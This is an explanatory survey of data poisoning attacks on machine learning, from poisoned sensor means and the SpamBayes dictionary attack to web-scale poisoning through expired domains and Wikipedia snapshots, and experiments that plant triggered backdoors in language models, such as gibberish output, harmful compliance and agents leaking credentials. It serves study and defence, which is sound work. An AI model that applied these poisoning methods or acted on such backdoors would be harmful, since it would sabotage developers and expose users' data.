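# Data poisoning: what the attacker can do and know, and how a learner keeps its model close to the clean one

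## The setting: a learner, an attacker and a training set

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds samples to a machine learning system's training set, or alters samples already there, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A spammer might want a mail filter to let one advertisement through, while a company bidding for a contract might want the filter to block a rival's bid. Neither has to break into a computer. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that an attacker can get false data into a system that trains on its users' data simply by opening an account.

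The same weakness exists at a much larger scale. Developers of large models gather training data from the open internet, and an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets they use, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The learner, meaning whoever runs the training, wants the model that honest data would have produced, but the training set may mix honest and malicious samples, and no sample is marked to show who added it or why.

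### What training does

A training set is a collection of samples, each usually pairing an input x with a label y, the right answer for that input. For a mail filter, x is a message and y is the verdict, spam or legitimate. For a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the next word. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A linear classifier, one of the simplest useful kinds of model, multiplies each feature of the input (such as a word's count or a pixel's brightness) by its own parameter and adds up the products. The sign of the total gives the class. Large language models have billions of parameters, but the procedure for setting them is broadly the same.

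That procedure needs a loss, written ℓ(θ; x, y), which is a number that is small when the model's output for x fits y and large when it does not. For numerical predictions a common choice is the squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and truth. Linear classifiers often use the hinge loss. Code the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1, and write ⟨θ, x⟩ for the weighted total; the hinge loss is then max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩). It is zero for a sample that sits comfortably on its proper side of the boundary. For a sample on the wrong side it grows with the distance, and it has no upper limit. Training means choosing the θ that makes the average loss over all n samples as small as possible:

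θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

A small loss on the training set is useful only if the model also does well on new samples. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the extreme case of a lookup table that stores the label of every training sample. Its training loss is zero, but it is no help in classifying a new message. A model is therefore judged on fresh samples that played no part in training. Its average loss on those samples is the test loss, and the share it gets wrong is the test error.

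Minimising the training loss is a sensible way to get a low test loss only if the training samples and the fresh ones come from the same source. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning*, and they see the central problem of secure learning as what to do once an attacker has broken it. Breaking it is easy because the sum above weights every term equally, so training shifts θ to reduce a large loss on a false sample just as it would for a genuine one.

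### The poisoning game

Researchers usually write the contest down as a game. The version in Steinhardt and colleagues has these steps:

1. The world supplies n clean samples, the set D_c.
2. The attacker looks at D_c and adds a set D_p of εn poisoned samples.
3. The learner trains on the union of D_c and D_p.
4. A tester measures the loss of the resulting model on fresh, clean data.

The learner wants that last number low and the attacker wants it high. Many attackers have a narrower goal, such as one wrong answer on one input, but the first three steps stay the same. The poison budget ε limits how many samples the attacker may add, as a fraction of the number of clean samples. With 10,000 clean samples and ε = 0.01, the attacker may add 100. Some papers define the budget as a share of the whole training set, which is ε/(1 + ε). The two are nearly equal for small budgets.

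The clean model is the one the learner's training procedure would have produced from D_c alone, and the poisoned model is the one the same procedure produces from the union of D_c and the attacker's samples. The clean model also makes mistakes, so the attack accounts only for the difference between the two models. An experimenter can train both and compare them, but a learner under attack cannot train the clean model without already knowing which samples to leave out.

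The attacker is assumed to know the clean data and the learner's whole procedure, including any defence. Security researchers call this a white-box attacker; a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and a black-box attacker almost none. Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption on the usual security grounds that a defence that depends on secrecy is a poor one and that determined attackers tend to work out the details anyway. The formal game of Barreno and colleagues from 2010 also has the learner pick a training procedure before the attacker moves.

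The attacker can add samples but cannot change existing ones. This fits systems that constantly take in new product reviews or insurance claims, where an attacker would have to break in to change a stored record. In other versions of this setting, the attacker can alter existing samples, and the budget limits how many.

A model can also be trained more than once. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes training from scratch, which starts from random parameters, from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model on further data. An attacker can poison either dataset. In fine-tuning, the clean model is the one that clean fine-tuning data would have produced from the same starting point.

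### Three false readings

The smallest example of this setting is the mean of a set of numbers. The mean is a trained model with one parameter, because it is the value that minimises the total squared error.

Suppose a sensor produces 100 clean readings with a mean of 10, and an attacker adds three false readings of 1,000 each. The new mean is (1,000 + 3,000)/103, or about 38.8. The attacker could move the mean to any value with just one false reading. A reading of 4,050, for example, would move it to exactly 50. The same can happen to more complex models. Steinhardt and colleagues write that a learner who trains naively on all the data "is doomed to failure", because even one poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily.

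Now suppose the learner refuses any reading above 20. The attacker's best three readings are 20 each, and the mean goes to 1,060/103, about 10.3. The general rule for a false value v is

shift in the mean = ε/(1 + ε) × (v − 10)

The first factor depends on the number of poisons and the second on how far each one can pull. With the cutoff in place, the attacker needs 100 false readings, as many as there are honest ones, to raise the mean to 15, and cannot raise it past 20 with any number of them.

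The example is a little too kind to the learner, because the cutoff of 20 came from nowhere. A learner who has no outside knowledge of what is plausible must get the cutoff from the data, and the data include the poison. Barreno and colleagues worked out a case of this in 2006. Their learner accepts only points within a fixed radius of the current mean, then recomputes the mean and repeats. The attacker places points right at the edge, on the side facing the goal. The mean moves, the edge moves with it, and the next false point can sit a little further out. Starting from N honest points, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) false ones to drag the centre a distance of D radii. For N = 100 that is 172 points for one radius and 639 for two. The price rises exponentially, which is some comfort, but there is no longer a ceiling. (The bound assumes that no further honest data arrive once the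 attack has begun. In a live system they would, and the attacker's job would be harder.)

### Noise, evasion and tampering

Training data contain many accidental errors, because people mislabel things and sensors fail. These errors tend to push the model in different directions and partly cancel, but an attacker can make every false sample push it the same way. A learner that tolerates noise well may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoning.

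Some of the earliest evidence for this comes from Polygraph, a system for stopping internet worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). Polygraph took a pool of suspicious network traffic and extracted the strings of bytes that copies of a worm had in common, as a signature that a firewall could use to block the worm. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the pool was unrelated traffic. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that 50% was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures if the attacker designed the noise. In this attack, the worm sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shares some random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes that the worm needs to function. Polygraph's grouping step then tends to pair each copy with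 its own decoy, so the resulting signature leaves out the bytes that would have identified the worm.

An accurate labelling process would keep those decoys out of the pool, but it would not be enough. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked the same system with correctly labelled samples. The samples were real worms carrying extra, useless strings. Polygraph built those strings into its signature, so later copies of the worm evaded detection by leaving some of them out. By the researchers' analysis, this attack could let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%. They observe that most learning algorithms come from settings where the training data have an indifferent source, such as nature, or a helpful teacher, whereas the teacher here is malicious.

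Poisoning also differs from evasion, which manipulates the input at test time and leaves the model unchanged. A spammer who misspells the telltale words in an advertisement is practising evasion. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, the spammer instead poisons the filter's training data with innocent-looking mail. Suppose the planned advertisement reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two contain the same words, so they are identical to a filter that only counts single words. Once the learner has retrained on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the filter is less likely to stop the advertisement. This retraining has to happen before the campaign starts. Backdoor attacks require access to both the training data and the test input. The attacker poisons the training data so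 that the model misbehaves when an input contains a chosen trigger, and later has to put that trigger into an input.

The third neighbouring attack is direct tampering with the model's parameters, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants compute updates to a shared model and a central server combines them, and in supply chains, where a vendor can add malicious code to a model before delivery. Cinà and colleagues add the case of a customer who gives clean data to an untrusted contractor and gets back a finished model. Cleaning the data doesn't help there, and the customer can do little except check the returned model. In data poisoning proper, the learner still runs an honest training procedure and the attacker can affect the model only through it, which gives the learner a chance to defend the model.

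### How NIST sorts attacks

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks on predictive systems along four dimensions: the learning method and stage of learning at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system useless (availability), to make it produce particular wrong outputs (integrity) or to extract private information. The taxonomy lists six capabilities, though the last is really a restriction: control of training data, the model, test inputs and source code, the ability to query a finished model, and a limit on control over labels. The executive summary counts a fifth dimension, whether the system is predictive or generative.

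The correctly labelled worms illustrate the scheme. The attack takes place at training time and targets integrity, since the worm is meant to get past the filter. The attacker controls the content of some training samples but not their labels, and knows the learning algorithm but does not need to see the rest of the traffic pool. If any one of these changed, the learner would face a different problem. For example, a defence that checks labels does nothing against this worm, though it might help considerably if the attacker relied on false labels.

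### Origins

According to NIST, the attack by Perdisci and colleagues is the first known case of poisoning. In the same year, Barreno and colleagues introduced the terms "causative" for attacks that alter the training process through the training data, and "exploratory" for attacks that leave training alone and probe or exploit the finished model. Some theoretical papers still use "causative attack" as a name for the poisoning game.

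In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They sent it emails that each contained an entire English dictionary. The learner correctly labels these emails as spam, then treats every word in them as slightly stronger evidence of spam. Adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so many legitimate messages that most users would have gained nothing from it.

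The attack changes the scores of rare words much more than those of common ones. When a training set has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word equal to the share of its appearances that were in spam. A fairly rare word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages has a raw score of about 0.05. After 101 dictionary emails are added, its score is about 0.83. A common word, found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam ones, moves only from 0.33 to 0.35. Measuring this attack as 1% of the messages is misleading because each attack email contains so many words. Nelson and colleagues report that by the time the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. As with the false readings of 1,000, there were few poisoned examples, but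 each had a very large influence.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) brought optimisation into the subject. A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary leaves as wide a margin as possible between two classes. Only the samples on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary, so one well-placed false sample can shift it. Biggio and colleagues trained such machines on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They gave a single image the wrong label, then changed its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's loss on a separate set of images. In the runs they showed, that one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an ordinary mislabelled image, which did far less harm than the finished one, and this allows a direct comparison between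 an accident and an attack of the same size.

The training sets were tiny, and the attacker knew every image in them, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. When they repeated the experiment on many random draws of the data, the results varied a lot between runs, but the average error rose steadily as they added attack points.

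## What the attacker can change, and how much poison is needed

The attacker in the handwritten-digit experiments could add images to the training set and choose their pixels and labels. Real attackers rarely control that much. What they can change depends mostly on where the learner gets its data.

### Kinds of access

Adding samples to the training set, which leaves the clean samples unchanged, is the easiest kind of access to get. Anyone can post a product review, send an email or publish a web page, and a learner that collects such data will collect the attacker's along with the rest.

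Replacing samples is harder than adding them, because the attacker must change data that the learner already holds or is about to fetch. It also does more damage per sample, since each poisoned sample takes the place of a clean one. Many large image datasets are only lists of links, so whoever controls the page behind a link can change what the learner downloads. The threat would be rare if learners kept their own copies of everything.

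In label flipping, the attacker changes y and leaves x alone. To do this, the attacker needs a role in the labelling process, for instance as a paid annotator or as a user whose clicks on a "report spam" button become labels. The inputs remain ordinary, which limits how much each one can change the model. The mislabelled digits, for example, did most of their harm only after the attacker also changed their pixels.

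Other attackers can change x, but only slightly. Usually the attacker may replace x with x + δ, where the size of every entry of δ stays below a small bound so that no pixel changes noticeably. If the label still fits the picture, this is a clean-label attack. It suits an attacker who publishes pictures that someone else will look at and label. If nobody looks at the data, a real attacker has no reason to respect the bound.

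An outsider can almost never perturb every sample, but the owner of the data can. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposed this as protection for people who do not want others to train models on their pictures. The owner adds faint noise that makes the training loss small before the model has learned anything about what the picture shows. Training changes the parameters only to reduce the loss, so the model learns the noise and little else. However, one owner seldom holds the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, adding noise to 40% of the images barely affected the trained model, which learned from the other 60%. The model still gained nothing from the protected pictures, which may be enough for some owners.

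Even full coverage has not protected data reliably. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), the original noise fails against adversarial training, in which the learner alters each training image to raise its loss and then trains on the altered version. The paper proposed a stronger noise. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) described a training method that defeated all the leading protections of the time. The owner is at a disadvantage because, contrary to the usual order, the owner has to publish first and the learner can choose a training procedure afterwards.

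The party that trains and publishes a model has the most access. Most backdoor research assumes an outsider who poisons at most 5% of the data, but *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison any share, up to the entire training set. Some of the experiments below assume this attacker, so their counts show how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs but not whether an outsider could insert that many.

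### Converting budgets

An attacker who adds εn samples to n clean ones controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the total, so ε = 0.30 gives about 23% poison. Conversely, a share p of the total corresponds to ε = p/(1 − p), so a training set that is 30% poison has ε of about 0.43. An attacker who instead replaces εn of the n samples controls a share of exactly ε and leaves the learner with only (1 − ε)n clean samples. A "30% attack" can therefore mean three different things, which matters when comparing a defence in one paper with an attack in another.

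Some researchers measure the amount of poisoned text in documents and others in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. The choice can matter a lot, as it did for the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes.

### Routes into web-scale data

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get samples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this in practice and found two ways to do it.

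The first attack exploits datasets published as lists of links. LAION-400M is an index of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Users have to download the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the index was made. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and serve a different image from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different data at the same address. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M, would have cost $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of every dataset the researchers examined, and 0.61% of the most exposed one, an old collection of faces.

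This attacker can replace images but cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list. It can still choose captions by buying domains whose images already have the words it needs. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack changed the model's classification of one chosen picture in 60% of cases. A second attack, meant to make an image filter treat a harmless picture as obscene, worked more than 90% of the time.

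They also checked that people still download these datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned.

The second route is through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but model developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach a page needs the false text to survive only briefly. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records, without making any edits, that such an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%. These estimates account only for timing. Wikipedia also limits how fast an account can edit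 and bans abusive addresses, so a real attacker would poison far fewer articles.

Both routes have fixes. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes, and a downloader can discard any image that does not match. Six of the datasets now come with such hashes. However, this check also discards many harmless images, because honest websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. For Wikipedia, holding each snapshot for a day before release would give editors time to correct it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

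Neither fix helps with general crawls of the web, which have no trusted original to compare against. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections and discussion pages, where strangers can add text to someone else's website. An attacker who uses them needs neither an expired domain nor good timing. The paper also gives a method for estimating how much of the planted text would survive crawling and the clean-up that follows. Only text that survives both adds to the number of poisoned documents in the training data.

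### Campaigns and incidents

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way and found none in the two datasets they searched, with data up to 2022. Only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

Since then some people have begun to poison training data openly. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to sabotage AI models by feeding false training data to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies. They ask website operators to insert links that lead crawlers to the poisoned text, according to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a report by The Register. Neither report gives a measured effect on any model. The effect depends on how many sites carry the links, how much of the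 text the crawlers keep, and whether the companies can detect and remove it. Outsiders can see little of this.

Other cases that look like poisoned training probably involve search. In August 2026, AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* described a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false stories for AI systems to absorb. For a time, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that President Trump had died of rabies. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Companies do not retrain large models overnight, so the chatbots were most likely reading the page through live search. This is a real weakness, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the false claim can disappear when the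 page is removed. The best evidence on data poisoning itself still comes from experiments.

### 250 documents

Until late 2025, most researchers expressed the attacker's budget for language models as a percentage of the training data. This reassured developers of large models, because developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage.

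Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 language models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double that amount. The researchers trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each setting.

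The simple backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the text is as hard to predict as if each token were drawn from 20 equally likely ones, and gibberish scores very high. The researchers counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed.

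The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model on its standard dataset and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well on both. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The explanation that Souly and colleagues suggest is that two effects roughly cancel. More clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so each poisoned document counts for more. There is independent support for the second half of this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, which was meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command. After all later training stages, the attack with their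 more effective trigger succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. (They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which makes the rates look higher than a single attempt would.)

The first half is less certain, because dilution may be weak. Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter models gave similar results when trained on half and on double the standard amount of text, and since these models were all the same size, model size could not have compensated for dilution. A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change what the model learns from the poisoned documents about what follows the trigger.

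In a second set of experiments, the researchers continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data with between 0.1% and 5% poison. The new backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. Its success rate was similar after the same number of poisoned samples, even when the share of poison in the data was very different. Putting many poisoned samples into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the backdoor.

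They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of harmless clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned samples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. An attacker could plausibly gain this kind of access because developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, but there is less research on how easily an attacker could infiltrate them.

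These results cover only a few simple responses to a fixed phrase: gibberish, a switch of language and compliance with a request. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would persist through the safety training used for commercial models.

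### Count or share?

Other attacks have needed far fewer or far more than 250 poisoned samples. In a small fine-tuning experiment, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that 23 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90%. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on agents, a rare-trigger attack on the largest model succeeded 20% of the time when 0.1% of the corpus was poison, but only 1.4% of the time at 0.0005%, which was still 2,500 documents. Those documents were only about 200 tokens each, so their total token count was close to that of Souly and colleagues' 250. The harder behaviour and the later training stages could both account for the weaker result. The corpus stayed the same size throughout, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. The runs at low shares also used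 a single seed.

The threshold also does not rise or fall consistently with model size. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in models of several sizes and found no clear pattern in which ones took hold. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications had success rates of 2 to 15% on one model with 8 billion parameters, but worked almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion. Yet the 8-billion-parameter model was among the easiest to backdoor into complying with requests it would normally refuse.

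*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner test by varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The attacker is the model's publisher, and the backdoor makes an agent leak the user's credentials when the trigger is present. The runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and a backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when 750 would have been 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

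Even in this experiment, the number of poisoned examples did not fully determine the outcome. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The share of poisoned examples also largely determined whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the successful backdoors, 31 of 36 fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who wants a concealed backdoor must therefore reach a minimum count without exceeding a maximum share. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in this experiment, so it is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, which covered a hundredfold range.

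Other attacks depend on the poisoned share of the training data. The simplest case is the false sensor readings, where doubling the number of both clean and false readings leaves the mean unchanged. The noise in *Unlearnable Examples* lost nearly all its effect on the model once most of the images were clean. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a language model's loss on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a hidden preference for a person or country, found that 2,000 poisoned samples in 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 in 10,000.

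These attacks all change how the model behaves on ordinary inputs, so every additional clean sample counteracts the poison. Clean data hardly counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger. As a rule of thumb, then, triggered backdoors need a certain number of poisoned samples, while availability attacks and general shifts in a model's attitudes need poison to make up a certain share of the training data. The rule is only approximate. For example, clean data should counteract a backdoor more when the trigger is a common word than when it is a nonsense string.

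According to The Register, the 250-document result inspired the founders of Poison Fountain, but that result concerns a model that works normally until it sees a trigger. The founders want to damage models in general, which seems to require poisoning a certain share of the training data. Even 0.1% of the text used for the 13-billion-parameter model would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained, and the amount needed would grow with the size of the dataset.

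### When clean data strengthen the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data makes the attack work, although both rules suggest that it is at worst harmless.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 samples contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these samples never answered in German. But when the researchers added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction, the new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

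The extra training steps do not explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned samples alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned samples without clean ones gave a rate of at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 samples, the rate was zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned, and highest, at 59%, when 30% were poisoned.

The effect also appears without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on data that included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled as 7. The patch also caused the classifier to label 9.8% of other digits as 7. This figure rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, but fell to 6.2% when they instead added 9,000 clean images of other digits.

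Their explanation is that the poisoned data are ambiguous. Every poisoned sample contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the model could attach the German habit to either. A small regression model shows how clean data settle the matter. Let t be the strength of the habit that the model attaches to the task, and g the strength that it attaches to the trigger. The n_p poisoned samples fit best when t + g = 1. The n_c clean samples contain the task without the habit, so they fit best when t = 0. Training also tends to keep the model near its starting point, which acts like a extra samples pulling t towards zero and c extra samples pulling g towards zero. The model then minimises

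n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + n_c)t² + c g²

Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + n_c)t = c g, and solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

In an ordinary conversation Michael does not ask for lists of numbers, so only g matters there. A name is a small part of a prompt, and the model must change more to attach a habit to the name than to the whole task. Clarke and colleagues therefore make c much larger than a, using a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, g is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean samples raises g to about 0.76.

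The formula also shows why the number of poisoned samples still matters. However much clean data the learner adds, g cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned samples but only 0.06 for 100. In the experiments, too, about 500 poisoned samples were necessary even with 100,000 clean ones. But the formula predicts that the best mixture is about half poison when the clean samples match the task exactly, while in the experiment it was 30% poison. The formula also implies that poisoned samples alone can never do much, yet a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from 50,000 of them without any clean data.

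The clean data have this effect only if they resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate went back to zero. This may help reconcile the result with that of Souly and colleagues, who varied only the amount of unrelated data. For every poisoned sample, their fine-tuning sets always included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, so the model had the contrast it needed at every level of dilution.

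Clarke and colleagues tested the effect only in fine-tuning, on two small language models and the digit classifier, so it is unknown whether an attacker could rely on it in pretraining. The effect already undermines one natural precaution. A learner who receives a suspicious batch of data might fine-tune a test model on that batch alone and check for bad behavior, but this test would have found none with the 5,000 number lists.

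## What the attacker knows

An attacker who can add samples to a training set still has to choose ones that will work, and some attacks require much more knowledge of the learner than others. Biggio and colleagues used every image in the training set to work out how to change the pixels of one. An attacker who sends dictionary emails to SpamBayes only has to know that the filter scores individual words and learns from incoming mail.

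### Four things to know

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, describe an attacker's knowledge with four items:

- the training data
- the features, meaning the properties of an input that the model uses
- the learning algorithm, including the loss it minimises
- the trained parameters

Knowing the parameters adds little if the attacker already knows the data, features and algorithm, because the attacker can then train the model and get the same parameters, apart from differences due to chance. In most poisoning attacks, the only parameters the attacker can know are those of the clean model, because the poisoned model does not exist yet when the attacker acts.

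An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four items. One with limited knowledge uses surrogates for the items it lacks. If the training data are secret, the attacker collects similar data, trains a model on them and designs the poison against that model. If the data are public but the algorithm is secret, the attacker trains a different kind of model on the real data. An attacker may also use a surrogate learner when the real algorithm is known but too difficult to attack directly. The attacker hopes the attack will transfer, meaning poison designed for the surrogate will also work on the learner's model.

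Cinà and colleagues also include the test samples in what an attacker may know. A targeted attack meant to change the prediction for one photograph may not work on another photograph of the same object, so the attacker needs the exact photograph in advance.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters | NIST label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | known | known | known | known | white-box |
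| Surrogate data | similar data | known | known | estimated | grey-box |
| Surrogate learner | known | known | substitute | estimated | grey-box |
| Surrogate data and learner | similar data | known | substitute | estimated | grey-box |
| Almost no knowledge | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | black-box |

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features but relies on surrogates for both the data and the algorithm. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) uses the term only for an attacker who knows none of the four items, and uses "white-box" for one who knows all four "at least partially".

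The black-box attacker described by Vassilev and colleagues may also query the finished model. Queries help a lot with evasion, because each one immediately shows whether a modified input gets through. They help less with poisoning, because the attacker sees the effect of a poisoned sample only after the learner has retrained. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning attacks use surrogates instead.

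### Knowing the defence

The four items leave out whether the attacker knows about the learner's defence. In the sensor example, an attacker who knows that the learner refuses readings above 20 sends readings of exactly 20. An attacker who does not know this sends readings of 1,000, which have no effect because the learner refuses them. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

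Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of the defence in their definition of a white-box attack, but many experiments don't give the attacker that knowledge. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the training data, features, model and loss but not the defence, and the paper classes this as limited knowledge. It tested one general attack, which takes the risk of detection into account, against several defences. The attack got past them, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one.

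An attack that succeeds without knowledge of the defence is good evidence against that defence, since an attacker who adapted to it could do at least as well. If the attack fails, the experiment is much weaker evidence that the defence works, because an attacker who knows how it works may still defeat it.

### Why assume full knowledge?

The usual argument for assuming a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning, recommending that researchers assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defence may still rely on secret values, but its designers should explain why those values can stay secret and have an efficient way to replace them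 after a leak.

Few of a learner's secrets meet this standard. A new random seed for each training run does, but a secret set of features doesn't, because replacing it means redesigning the system. A leaked training set may be impossible to replace.

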